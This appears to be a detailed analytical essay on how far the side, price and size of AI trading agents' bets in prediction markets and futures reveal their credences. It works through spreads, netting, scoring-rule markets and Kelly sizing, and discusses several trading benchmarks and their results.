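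The size of the sums also affected some models' choices. In a separate test with dollar gambles, GPT-5.6 went by expected value when the average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average to avoid the gamble. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% at the smallest stakes and 24% at the largest. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to expected value throughout. People also become more cautious as stakes rise, especially when the payoffs are real, and Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have learned this pattern from human writing. Their safety training could also explain it.

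The prompts in these experiments varied the consequences of a choice, but did not describe some consequences as real and others as hypothetical. Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether any of the models treated the stakes as real. Other experiments address the question less directly. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored how well a model's choices fitted a single set of preferences. Deleting the payment scheme from the prompt lowered a GPT model's score on risky choices by only 0.004, but multiplying the stakes by ten or more made a Qwen model's choices markedly less consistent. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), an experiment on collusion, a trading agent traded more when memos from its management reported losses than when they reported gains. This shows that news about money can change a model's trades, but it does not show that the model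 distinguishes real money from pretend money.

### What live trading changes

Real markets change the trading record, however the model regards the stakes. Prediction Arena's live orders often failed because no one took the other side, while its simulated orders never failed for that reason. The live models also had to pay the spread, the gap between the price at which a trader can buy and the price at which she can sell. Zhang and colleagues put it at often two to five cents on a one-dollar contract. A model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 has lost two cents even if the market hasn't moved. The live and simulated accounts used different models over different periods, so comparing them can show how orders were carried out but not whether real money changed what the models tried to do.

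Failed orders also distort the record of what a model believed. Suppose a new forecast comes out while a model is deciding to buy a contract on rain tomorrow at 60 cents. If the forecast makes rain less likely, other traders will sell at 60 and the order succeeds. If it makes rain more likely, they want a higher price and the order fails. The model's completed trades will then contain too many of its mistakes. Traders call this adverse selection, and it was one of Nof1's reasons for using real capital.

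Costs can keep a model out of the market. If its credence is 0.62, the price is 60 cents and the fee is three cents, it should not buy, so the lack of an order doesn't show that it agrees with the market.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what one simulation left out. Between June and August 2026, users of the DXAP platform ran hundreds of agents that traded perpetual futures, mostly in paper accounts at live prices. The simulation charged fees, but large orders did not move the price, and there were no regular payments between long and short traders. It also force-closed losing positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have. Some agents reported income from the missing payments, so they did not understand how their own market worked. Over the first seven weeks, the agents lost $217,000 in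 realised trades at a standard fee, and would have lost $148,000 without fees.

Barton and colleagues also include 5,035 real-money trades in their data, but they analyse these together with the paper trades and do not compare the two. A comparison would be hard to interpret because only six users traded real money, and they had chosen to do so.

A careful simulation could reproduce most of these costs by charging accurate fees and rejecting orders at realistic rates. The costs are therefore a reason to prefer a realistic market, whether or not anyone can lose money in it.

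### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly varied whether a model is told that its stakes are real or hypothetical and then compared its bets on the same events. The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers would save snapshots of prediction markets, each with the prices, the contract's rules, the latest news and the state of the account, and give each snapshot to the same model many times, changing only one passage. In some runs, the passage would say that the orders use a customer's savings and that she will bear any loss. In others, it would say that the balance is simulated, and in the rest it would not mention whether the money is real. The bankroll, fees and rules for filling orders would stay the same.

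Half the runs in each group should include the instruction to maximise profit and half should omit it, to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the stakes. The researchers should collect stated probabilities in separate runs, so that a number the model has just written down can't influence its order. They could also ask the model in other runs whether it thinks the money is real. To avoid lying to it, they could carry out a random selection of the "real" orders and say so in the passage, much as economists sometimes pay only a few of their participants.

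Barton and colleagues have already done something similar to compare models, replaying 416 recorded trading situations. This cost $8.25 for a Qwen model and $203.61 for Claude Fable 5. When they ran the same situation three times and required a trade, Claude changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90 to 95%. With so much random variation, a single pair of orders could not show the effect of the stakes, so the experiment would need many repetitions.

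If the model stated the same probabilities in every group but bet less when it thought the money was real, the stakes would have changed how much risk it was willing to take. If neither its orders nor its probabilities differed between groups, a paper account with realistic costs would provide as good evidence as a funded one. Real money would make a model's bets better evidence of belief only if the orders in the "real" group followed the model's stated probabilities more closely, or if both its orders and its probabilities were more accurate once the events were settled.

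## What the side and price of an order show

Suppose an event contract has a bid of 48 cents and an ask of 52. The bid is the highest price anyone is currently offering to pay for the contract, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell it. An agent buys one contract at 52 cents and pays a fee of 1 cent. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit, and it plans to hold the contract until settlement, then with a credence of *p* its expected profit in cents is

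100*p* − 53.

The expected profit from the purchase is positive only if *p*, the agent's credence, is above 0.53. The purchase therefore gives a lower limit on the credence, which could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.

An agent that thinks the event unlikely can buy the "no" contract, which pays a dollar if the event does not happen. A yes contract and a no contract together always pay one dollar, so a bid of 48 cents for yes is equivalent to an offer to sell no at 52, as Kalshi's developer guide explains. With the fee, no also costs 53 cents, so an agent that buys it must have a credence in the event below 0.47. An agent that trades neither contract could have any credence from 0.47 to 0.53.

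This range widens with the gap between bid and ask. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) gives two examples from Intrade, a prediction market of the time. In January 2012, the bid and ask for Barack Obama's re-election corresponded to probabilities of 53.3% and 53.9%. For Sarah Palin endorsing Mitt Romney, they were 15.1% and 99.0%, so a trader who ignored that contract could have had almost any credence in the endorsement.

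An observer also needs the price the agent paid. Polymarket usually displays the midpoint between bid and ask, so a contract with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 appears at 37. But an agent that buys at the ask pays 40 cents, so its purchase implies a credence above 0.40.

Fees can depend on the price too. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), a benchmark that replays recorded Kalshi markets, charges 1.75 cents for an immediate purchase at 50 cents and about 0.6 cents for one at 90. It also prompts the model to be conservative and trade only when it sees a clear edge. A model that follows this instruction will pass up small expected profits, which widens, by an unknown amount, the range of credences compatible with not trading.

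Several decisions at different prices narrow the range. If an agent buys when the total cost is 53 cents and declines when it is 60, and its credence stayed the same between the two decisions, that credence lies between 0.53 and 0.60. But prices often move because of news, which may also have changed the agent's credence.

### Order books and scoring-rule markets

In one kind of market, a trade can reveal the trader's exact credence. The economist Robin Hanson designed it around a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting her true credence. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) explains that anyone can replace the market's current forecast with her own. She receives the score of her new forecast and pays the score of the one she replaced. In practice, she buys contracts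 from, or sells them to, a program that always quotes a price and raises it a little with each purchase.

In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* receives *b* ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and *b* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not. A negative amount is a loss, and *b* sets the size of the payoffs. Suppose that *b* is $100, the price is 0.50 and the trader's credence is 0.70. Her expected profit depends on the price at which she stops.

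| Price at which she stops | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $18.23 | $22.31 | $6.07 |
| 0.70 | $33.65 | $51.08 | $8.23 |
| 0.80 | $47.00 | $91.63 | $5.41 |

She does best to stop buying when the price reaches 0.70, because each extra contract costs less than she thinks it is worth before that point and more after it. The buying and selling prices are also the same, so she expects to profit from trading whenever her credence differs from the price at all. If she doesn't trade, her credence must equal the price.

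The result requires a trader who is risk-neutral and short-sighted, meaning that she considers only the profit from her current trade. A trader who also considered later trades might hold back at first to keep others from learning what she knows. The trader also needs enough money because, as Fortnow and Sami point out, a trader with a limited budget moves the price only part of the way to her credence. If the trader in the example could afford to lose only $30, she would stop at about 0.63, and her trade would again give only a lower limit on her credence.

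In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had three language model agents trade in such a market, giving them £1,000 each and private clues about whether a contract would pay. In the easiest version, the contract paid if at least two of three facts were true. Each fact had an even chance of being true, and each agent knew whether one of them was. If the first agent to trade knows its fact is true, it should believe the contract has a 75% chance of paying and move the price to 0.75. The second agent can infer the first fact from that price and, if its own fact is also true, should move the price to 1.

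Galanis could therefore compare the actual prices with those that correct reasoning would produce. The more capable teams followed the predicted prices closely in the two easier versions, but stayed near 0.50 in the two harder ones. In April 2026 he ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in all but the hardest version, where many markets still ended near 0.50 although the contract was worth nothing. The agents may have been unable to solve the puzzle, in which case 0.50 could have been their real credence. They could also have solved it and traded badly, but this is less likely because the prompt listed how far various trades would move the price.

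Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, where traders buy from and sell to each other at prices they choose. Zhang and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that Hanson's rule provides the theoretical basis for truthful reporting on these exchanges. An agent with a credence of 0.70 could keep buying until the price reached 70 cents, but it may buy only the few contracts on offer at 52 cents and then stop because it runs out of money, reaches the harness's limit on position size, or prefers to wait for another seller at 52.

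An agent that values a contract at 70 cents would leave a bid below 70 cents in the order book, because buying at 70 cents would earn nothing on average. Its bid therefore would not reveal its credence. The amount it buys is further evidence, but that depends on both its credence and its appetite for risk.

### Buying to resell

The limit of 0.53 also assumes that the agent is betting on the event. Suppose its credence is only 0.40, but it expects other traders to bid 60 cents tomorrow. It can buy today for 53 cents including the fee, sell tomorrow for 59 cents after another fee, and make 6 cents whether or not the event happens. The purchase then implies that the agent expects to resell for more than 54 cents, its break-even price, but implies nothing about its credence in the event.

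Prediction Arena's prompt offered models two strategies, holding a position to the end or trading on price movements. For the second, it suggested identifying a target price and a reason for the price to move. A model's written reasoning may show which strategy it chose, but the order looks the same either way. All six models sold more than half of their positions early, and GPT-5.2 held only 16.6% to the end.

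Zhang and colleagues treat the first purchase a model made in each market as a prediction, and count it as correct if that side won. But an agent that buys at 20 cents only needs to think that side has slightly more than a 20% chance of winning, so it may well expect that side to lose. If it plans to resell, it may have no opinion about the outcome.

An agent may also sell early without having planned to and without changing its mind. Suppose its credence stays at 0.56. It buys at a total cost of 53 cents because the contract is worth 56 to it. If the bid rises to 60, it can sell for 59 after the fee, more than the contract is worth to it. A sale at a loss is better evidence that the agent changed its mind. If it was betting on the outcome when it paid 53 cents, and later sells for 44 after the fee, its credence has probably fallen from above 0.53 to below 0.44. But it may instead have needed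 the cash for a better bet, or followed an instruction to cut losses.

### Buying the other side to close a position

On Kalshi, an agent closes a yes position by buying no contracts, and the exchange cancels the two against each other, which is called netting. Suppose an agent buys ten yes contracts at 52 cents each and, when the bid for yes has risen to 60 cents, buys ten no contracts at 40 cents each. The ten pairs cost $9.20 and the exchange immediately pays $10 for them, so the agent makes 80 cents before fees, the same as if it had sold its yes contracts at 60 cents.

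If an agent bought yes and later closed the position to take a profit, a list of its orders would show a purchase of yes followed by a purchase of no. A reader could easily conclude that the agent first thought the event likely and then thought it unlikely. Kalshi's *Order direction (outcome_side and book_side)* confirms that buying no and selling yes have the same direction in the exchange's data. The public trade feed reports the direction of the order that triggered each trade, but not whether the trader was opening or closing a position.

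The observer therefore has to track what the agent holds. Interactive Brokers' *Executions and Netting* gives the example of a customer who holds 100 yes contracts and buys ten no contracts. The broker reports a purchase of ten no contracts and nets it against her position. This leaves her with 90 yes contracts, so she is still betting that the event will happen.

If the agent with ten yes contracts had bought 25 no contracts at 40 cents, the first ten would have closed its position and the other 15 would have been a new bet against the event. With the 1-cent fee, that bet implies a credence in the event below 0.59. The agent could have made this reversal with an unchanged credence of 0.56, because the yes price moved from below that credence to above it.

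### When a model does not trade

During three days of paper trading in Prediction Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi. If it agreed with the market, its credence must have been within a few cents of the price for every contract it was offered. It may also have formed no opinion about most of them, or required a larger edge before betting.

Gemini made 76 simulated trades on Polymarket over the same three days, so it was not generally unwilling to bet. On Polymarket it could search the whole exchange for markets, which may have helped it find contracts it considered mispriced. Simulated orders always went through, so a shortage of sellers cannot explain its inactivity on Kalshi. Grok 4.1 Fast did the opposite with real money, making 129 trades on Kalshi and none in a month on Polymarket. Failed orders may partly explain why it made no trades on Polymarket.

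A decision not to trade is therefore evidence about credence only if the records show that the model considered the contract. What the model already owns also matters. In the opening example, an agent with no position and a credence of 0.50 would not trade. An agent that had bought yes at a credence of 0.60 would also place no order if its credence fell to 0.50, because it could sell for only 47 cents after the fee.

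### Perpetual futures

The limits so far come from a contract with two possible payoffs. A long position in a perpetual future gives no such limit, because a trader can go long while thinking the price is more likely to fall than rise.

An exit plan, however, can turn a trade into a bet on a specific event. Suppose an agent goes long and plans to take profits if the price rises by 6% and cut its losses if it falls by 3%. If it sticks to the plan, it should expect to make money only if its credence that the price will reach the higher level first is above one third, because at one third the expected gain equals the expected loss (⅓ × 6 = ⅔ × 3). Claude's bitcoin trade in Alpha Arena had a plan of this kind. But the agent can usually close the position early, and then even this lower limit on its credence doesn't hold.

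### A stake in the outcome

People buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down. They accept a bet that loses money on average because it pays when they would need the money most. An agent's contract may serve the same purpose if the agent already stands to gain or lose from the event.

Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the small stakes de Finetti recommended solve this problem only if the rest of the bettor's fortune is independent of the event.

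Suppose a shopkeeper has $100, will lose $50 of it if there is a strike, and has a credence of one half in the strike. If she values money by its logarithm, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her when she has $50 as when she has $100. For a very small bet that pays if there is a strike, the fair price per dollar of payout is therefore

(0.5 × 2) ÷ (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.67.

The betting interpretation would give her a credence of 0.67, and a smaller bet would not correct the error. Kadane and Winkler note in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) that the distortion disappears if a person values every dollar equally.

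A trading agent's most obvious outside stakes are its other positions. If it holds many contracts that pay when New York is warm, it may limit its losses by buying one that pays when New York is cold, even at a price slightly above its credence that the city will be cold. An observer with the full account record can check for this, which is rarely possible with a human trader. The agent's owner may have other investments that the record does not show, but these affect the agent's orders only if the agent knows about them.

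A model might also care about an outcome for reasons unrelated to money. Prediction Arena's markets included a series on AI model rankings, in which a model could bet on its own developer. Wanting the developer to win would not distort the bet if the model valued each dollar equally whoever won. That preference might make the model overconfident about the developer's chances, but the bet would still reflect the model's actual credence.

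## What the size of a bet shows

The size of an agent's bet shows how far its credence is above the price only if the agent holds some money back and an observer knows how it decides how much to bet. Such an agent might buy more of a 60-cent contract when it is nearly certain of a payout than when it sees a slight edge. A risk-neutral agent would spend all its money whether its credence was 0.61 or 0.95, because betting one's entire wealth on a favourable gamble maximises expected profit, as Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) point out in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*.

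### The Kelly fraction

A bettor who stakes everything each time will eventually lose it all. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes a bankroll grow fastest over a long series of bets.

Suppose a bettor has a bankroll of $1 and spends a fraction *f* of it on event contracts at a price of *q* dollars each. She gets *f*/*q* contracts. If the event happens, she ends up with

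1 − *f* + *f*/*q* = 1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*,

and if it does not, she has 1 − *f*. Each bet multiplies her bankroll by one of these two numbers. Because the multiplications compound, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. If her credence is *p*, that average is

*p* ln(1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, finds the best stake by setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero, which gives

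*p*(1 − *q*)/(*q* + *f*(1 − *q*)) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves *p* − *q* = *f*(1 − *q*), so the Kelly fraction is

*f* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

With a credence of 0.70 and a price of 0.60, she should stake 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or a quarter of her bankroll. If her credence is below the price, *f* is negative and she should buy the "no" contract instead.

Daniel Bernoulli's bettor values each doubling of her wealth equally. She therefore maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, so she would stake exactly the Kelly fraction. That fraction reflects a particular attitude to risk, and a more cautious bettor with the same credence would stake less.

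### From a stake to a credence

An observer who knows that a bettor follows Kelly can turn the formula round:

*p* = *q* + *f*(1 − *q*).

If she stakes 10% of her bankroll at a price of 0.60, her credence is 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.64.

Many bettors deliberately stake less than the full Kelly amount because their credences may be wrong. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) explains that Kelly sizing treats a forecaster's disagreement with the market as a true edge, and can make positions far too large when the forecaster has estimated that edge badly. Suppose a bettor's credence is 0.76, the price is 0.60 and the market is right. Under full Kelly, she stakes 40% of her bankroll on a bet with no edge. If she keeps repeating the mistake, her bankroll will shrink by about 6% per bet in the long run, compared with about 0.3% if she stakes a quarter as much. The trading software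 in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) uses quarter Kelly for this reason.

If a bettor stakes a share *w* of the Kelly fraction, her credence is *q* + (*f*/*w*)(1 − *q*). The credence behind a 10% stake at a price of 0.60 then depends heavily on *w*:

| Share of Kelly | Implied credence |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.64 |
| Half | 0.68 |
| Quarter | 0.76 |
| One tenth | 1.00 |

Someone with a modest edge and someone who is certain could make the same purchase. If the bettor staked more than the Kelly criterion recommends, their credence could be anywhere between 0.60 and 0.64.

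The right stake also depends on the price. An edge of four cents justifies a full-Kelly stake of 40% when the contract costs 90 cents, but only 4.4% when it costs 10 cents. A larger stake therefore indicates higher credence only when the price is the same. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, the play-money study, kept the price the same by offering even odds on every bet. The more the models bet, the more often they were right, so larger bets did reflect higher confidence.

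The Kelly formula would still have given the wrong credences. A bet of 1,000 coins was 0.1% of the starting bankroll, which at even odds implies a credence of 0.5005, but the models won about three quarters of bets that small. One reason is that the formula covers a single bet, while the models placed 150 at once in each round and could not stake more than their bankroll in total. Some stakes also had little to do with the question. Qwen 3 Max sized its bets most like a Kelly bettor overall, but in the opening round of one run it staked one coin on every question.

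### Caution and deference look the same

Betting a share of Kelly is mathematically identical to betting full Kelly on a different belief. Let a bettor with credence *p* stake a share *w* of Kelly, and define a second belief that mixes her credence with the market price:

*p*′ = *wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*.

Someone who held this belief and bet full Kelly would stake (*p*′ − *q*)/(1 − *q*). But

*p*′ − *q* = *wp* + (1 − *w*)*q* − *q* = *w*(*p* − *q*),

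so her stake would be *w*(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), exactly what the first bettor stakes. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove this identity and offer it as a justification for betting less than full Kelly.

It is hard to infer a bettor's belief from the size of her bet, because different beliefs can lead to the same stake. Suppose a bettor stakes 10% of her bankroll at a price of 0.60. She could be a cautious bettor who thinks the event is 76% likely and bets quarter Kelly. Or her own research could have suggested 76%, but she gave the market price three times as much weight, so she now believes 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.64 and bets full Kelly. The order is the same in both cases, although the credences differ by 12 percentage points.

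Giving weight to the price can be reasonable. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that it follows from ordinary probability theory if the bettor's estimate is based on some number of past observations and she thinks the price is based on others. If she has seen 10 comparable cases and believes the price reflects 30 others, she should give her own estimate a weight of one quarter. They also note that, in theory, a rational trader facing other rational traders should give her own estimate no weight, and so would never bet, because the price already reflects at least as much information as she has.

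### What a position cap hides

Prediction Arena limits an agent's stake in each market to 15% of its account. At a price of 0.60, a full-Kelly bettor reaches that limit at a credence of 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.66. Every full-Kelly bettor with a higher credence stakes the same 15%, so an observer can't tell a credence of 0.67 from one of 0.99, a loss of information that statisticians call censoring.

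Bettors reach the cap with a smaller edge on more expensive contracts. At a price of 0.20, a full-Kelly bettor reaches it with a credence of 0.32, an edge of 12 cents, but at 0.90 an edge of 1.5 cents is enough. More cautious bettors need a larger edge. At a price of 0.60, a quarter-Kelly bettor reaches the cap only with a credence of 0.84.

Zhang and colleagues chose the 15% limit so that a model could not lose everything on one trade and drop out of the contest. They acknowledge that the limit is in tension with measuring intelligence, and give the example of a model that correctly identifies a 90% chance that a contract priced at 60 cents will pay out. Under full Kelly betting, the model would stake 75% of its account, five times the limit. Under quarter Kelly, it would stake nearly 19%, which is still above the limit.

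But the models may not have reached the cap often. The largest loss on any settled position was $927.64, by the early version of Grok 4.20, while a losing position at the cap would have cost well over $1,000. GPT-5.2's largest loss was only $124.12, between 1% and 2% of its account. If it was betting full Kelly, a stake of that size implies an edge of less than two cents at any price, which would barely cover the cost of trading. More likely, it was betting well below Kelly, giving the market price a lot of weight, or failing to find more contracts at the price it wanted. Conviction was also only one of four factors the prompt listed for sizing positions, along with timing, risk and available capital.

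### The same forecasts with smaller bets

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model's bet size can change while its forecasting stays the same. Elm Wealth, an investment firm, had earlier devised a game, the Crystal Ball Challenge. Players see a front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before publication, with any mention of market moves blacked out, and bet on American shares and 30-year government bonds. They can bet in either direction and use borrowed money. The game has 15 front pages, one from each year from 2008 to 2022. When Elm Wealth gave 120 people with financial training $50 each to play, they broke even on average and about one in six went bust, mainly because they sized their bets badly.

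Elm Wealth then had four language models play ten times each with a simulated $1 million. It told them to act as a typical middle-aged, wealthy American investor whose pension covered basic needs and whose entire financial wealth was in the game. The models' average share position ranged from 6.9 times their wealth for GPT-5 to 11.9 times for Grok 4 Fast. At 12 times, a 9% market move against the position wipes out the account, and American shares have moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000.

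Elm Wealth judged these bets by the Merton share, a rule for sizing investments. Under this rule, a portfolio's volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) should equal the investor's expected Sharpe ratio divided by a measure of their risk aversion. Elm Wealth took 2 to 4 as the usual range for risk aversion and assumed a generous daily Sharpe ratio of 0.3 for the models. That gives a daily volatility of 7.5% to 15%, but the models' portfolios had a daily volatility of about 20% to 40%.

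A bettor with Bernoulli's logarithmic preferences has a risk aversion of 1, so the Merton share equals the Kelly stake. By that standard, two of the models look much less reckless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.31 with a volatility of 33%, and GPT-5 achieved 0.21 with 19%, so both bet close to full Kelly for the Sharpe ratios they achieved. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ratios of 0.12 and 0.02, bet far too much for either kind of investor. But none of the models knew its Sharpe ratio in advance, so the size of Claude's bets can't show whether it was willing to take more risk or overestimated its skill. Its 33% volatility could mean that it expected to do about as well as it did and had a risk aversion of 1. If it instead applied a risk aversion of 3, it must have expected a Sharpe ratio of about 1, three times what it achieved.

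Elm Wealth also tested versions of the models with more capacity for reasoning, which it told to read *The Missing Billionaires*, its own book on sizing investments, before playing. The hit ratio in the table is the share of bets in the right direction.

| Model | Mean share bet, as a multiple of wealth | Daily volatility | Hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.2, then 1.7 | 19.5%, then 4.8% | 67.9%, then 65.3% |
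| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.6, then 3.3 | 53.3%, then 9.9% | 55.3%, then 57.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 6.1, then 1.1 | 27.0%, then 4.1% | 62.6%, then 61.5% |

An observer who assumed full Kelly betting throughout would conclude that Claude's expected Sharpe ratio had fallen from about 0.20 to 0.05, but its actual ratio fell only from 0.50 to 0.47.

The hit ratio does not distinguish between models that the book made more cautious and models that it made less sure of their forecasts, because both would make smaller bets in the same direction and be right just as often. Greater caution is the more natural explanation, since the book is about how much to invest and not how to forecast. Elm Wealth, which wrote the book, reports no comparison with another text, so any long document about investment risk might have had a similar effect.

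Its figures for individual front pages are another reason not to treat bet size as a measure of good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average bet on shares over the ten plays was in the wrong direction for four of the 15 front pages. Those four bets averaged 13 times its wealth, compared with about 9 times for the other 11. Fifteen days are too few to establish that its larger bets were worse, but there is no sign in these figures that they were better.

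### Knowing the formula and not using it

All four models in the Crystal Ball experiment explained Kelly betting well when Elm Wealth asked them to bet on a biased coin. The coin problem stated the probability, but a model betting on a market has to estimate the probability itself and then base the size of its bet on that estimate.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) simulated a full season of betting on English football. Five models each played the season five times and could write their own forecasting code. Nearly every model discussed Kelly in its reasoning, yet in nine of the 25 runs the model placed its bets without a principled way of sizing them, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly fraction but never ran it. In one of these seven, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct quarter-Kelly function and later accidentally staked 98% of its remaining bankroll on Burnley against Luton.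 Taken as a full-Kelly bet, that stake implies a credence of at least 0.98, and under quarter Kelly no credence could justify it.

A model can also apply the formula correctly to a probability it doubts. The instructions in KellyBench required agents to follow a rule-based system. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that the edge its forecasting code had found on a Burnley match was implausible, but followed the code anyway. Its stake therefore reflected the code's calculation and was poor evidence of what Claude believed.

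Two other runs by Opus show both sides of the mixing identity. In one, after a series of losses, Opus cut its stakes from a quarter of Kelly to 0.15 of Kelly. In the other, it decided its forecasts had no advantage over the market and blended market prices into them. If Opus had a credence of 0.76 at a price of 0.60, the cut in the first run would have reduced its stake from 10% to 6% of its bankroll. An observer who still assumed quarter Kelly would think its credence had dropped to about 0.70.

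### Habits of size

Models given the same prompt choose very different bet sizes. In test runs before Alpha Arena and in its first season, Nof1 found that Qwen3-Max consistently took the largest positions, often several times those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen also reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, regardless of their results. Because the prompt tied bet size to confidence, Qwen's large positions may reflect high credences, a preference for risk, or a habit of reporting high confidence scores.

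The size of a leveraged position also differs from the amount at stake. Nof1 found that Qwen set the narrowest exit levels, so it planned to lose less per dollar of position than the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a bitcoin trade worth more than six times its account, but it planned to exit if bitcoin's price reached $106,361, which put only $997 at risk, or 9.7% of the account.

If Claude had been certain to hold until bitcoin reached either that level or its target of $111,000, the trade would have been equivalent to buying an event contract at about 0.35. On that assumption, a full Kelly bet of this size implies a credence of 0.41 that bitcoin would reach the target first. Claude reported a confidence of 0.72. If that was its credence in the same event, a full Kelly bettor would have risked 57% of the account, and Claude risked about one sixth of that.

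Claude's written reasoning suggests a simpler origin for the number. Claude proposed to put up $3,323, which was 40% of its available cash, with twentyfold leverage. Multiplying $3,323 by 20 and dividing by the price of bitcoin gives 0.62, the quantity it bought. The calculation doesn't use a probability, though Claude's confidence may have influenced its choice of 40%.

Similar differences appear when the events are simple. For Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, four models gave probabilities for all 104 matches of the tournament and could stake up to a virtual $100 on each. They agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Under an identical prompt, they staked very different amounts:

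| Model | Bets | Total staked | Mean stake | Correlation of stake with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | $21 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | $27 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | $84 | 0.54 |
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | $61 | 0.85 |

Ding and colleagues call Grok's staking Kelly-like because it bet more when it was more confident. But a Kelly stake depends on the gap between credence and price, and the correlation between Grok's stakes and that gap was only 0.13. Claude's stakes were negatively correlated with its confidence because it staked more on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced. A Kelly bettor may do the same. She would stake 12.5% of her bankroll on an outcome with a credence of 0.30 and a price of 0.20, but 6.7% on one with a credence of 0.72 and a price of 0.70. Claude was poor at judging which prices were wrong,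 and it lost 18% of what it staked.

It is also unclear what the bankroll was. A model that treated each $100 as a separate allowance, with no effect on later matches, could reasonably stake all of it on any positive edge, as Gemini nearly did.

OpenAI's models have tended to place small bets in several of these settings. GPT-5 took much smaller positions than Qwen in Alpha Arena, GPT-5.2 had small losses on individual trades in Prediction Arena, and GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low in HKU Business School's currency-trading contest. Because this tendency appears in bets on bitcoin, the weather and currencies, it is unlikely to come from beliefs about particular events. It could come from caution, or from a general lack of confidence in the models' own forecasts.

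Agents also sometimes ignore information that should affect how much they bet. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions from the DXAP platform, most of them in paper accounts, into six groups by the asset's recent price volatility. Prices in the most volatile group fluctuated nearly six times as much as in the calmest, but the median leverage was 5.0 in all six. Under the Merton share, an agent with the same expected Sharpe ratio in each market should have used about a sixth as much leverage in the most volatile group as in the calmest. Users' risk settings affected how much agents bet, but requiring agents to work out how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position did not. This suggests that leverage was largely fixed before the agent looked at the market.

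### What bets at several prices could recover

A single bet cannot separate credence from caution because it gives one equation with two unknowns, *p* and *w*. Two bets at different prices could provide both, as long as neither unknown has changed. Suppose a bettor stakes 10% of her bankroll when the price is 0.60 and, starting again with no position, would stake 5% at 0.70. The formula for a share of Kelly gives

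0.10 × 0.40 = *w*(*p* − 0.60)
0.05 × 0.30 = *w*(*p* − 0.70).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.025 = 0.10*w*, so *w* is 0.25 and *p* is 0.76. At 0.70, a full-Kelly bettor with a fixed credence of 0.64 would instead have staked 8.6% on the event not happening.

The prices need to be far apart. The same quarter-Kelly bettor would stake 10% at a price of 0.60 and 9.6% at 0.61. If she rounded the second stake to 10%, the calculation would show that she bets a tenth of Kelly and has a credence of 1.00. Models often choose round numbers, and their choices vary when researchers repeat the same prompt, so an observer would need many bets over a wide range of prices.

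Live trading rarely provides them in a usable form, because the news that moves a price may also change the agent's credence, and the agent may already hold the contract. If the quarter-Kelly bettor bought at 0.60 and the price rose to 0.70, her contracts would be worth 11.5% of her bankroll and she would want to hold only 5%, so she would sell more than half of them even though she still thought the contract was underpriced. An observer therefore has to work from the total holding after each decision. In Alpha Arena even that would not have helped, because the models could not adjust an open position.

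Researchers could avoid these problems by giving a model the same saved news and an empty account many times, changing only the price. They could then estimate *p* and *w* from the average stake at each price. The stakes would not show whether *w* measures caution or deference to the price. A bettor who adjusts her own estimate toward whatever price she sees would believe 0.64 at a price of 0.60 and 0.715 at 0.70. Betting full Kelly on those beliefs, she would stake 10% and 5%, the same as the cautious bettor whose credence stays at 0.76. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask the model for a probability after it has seen the price.

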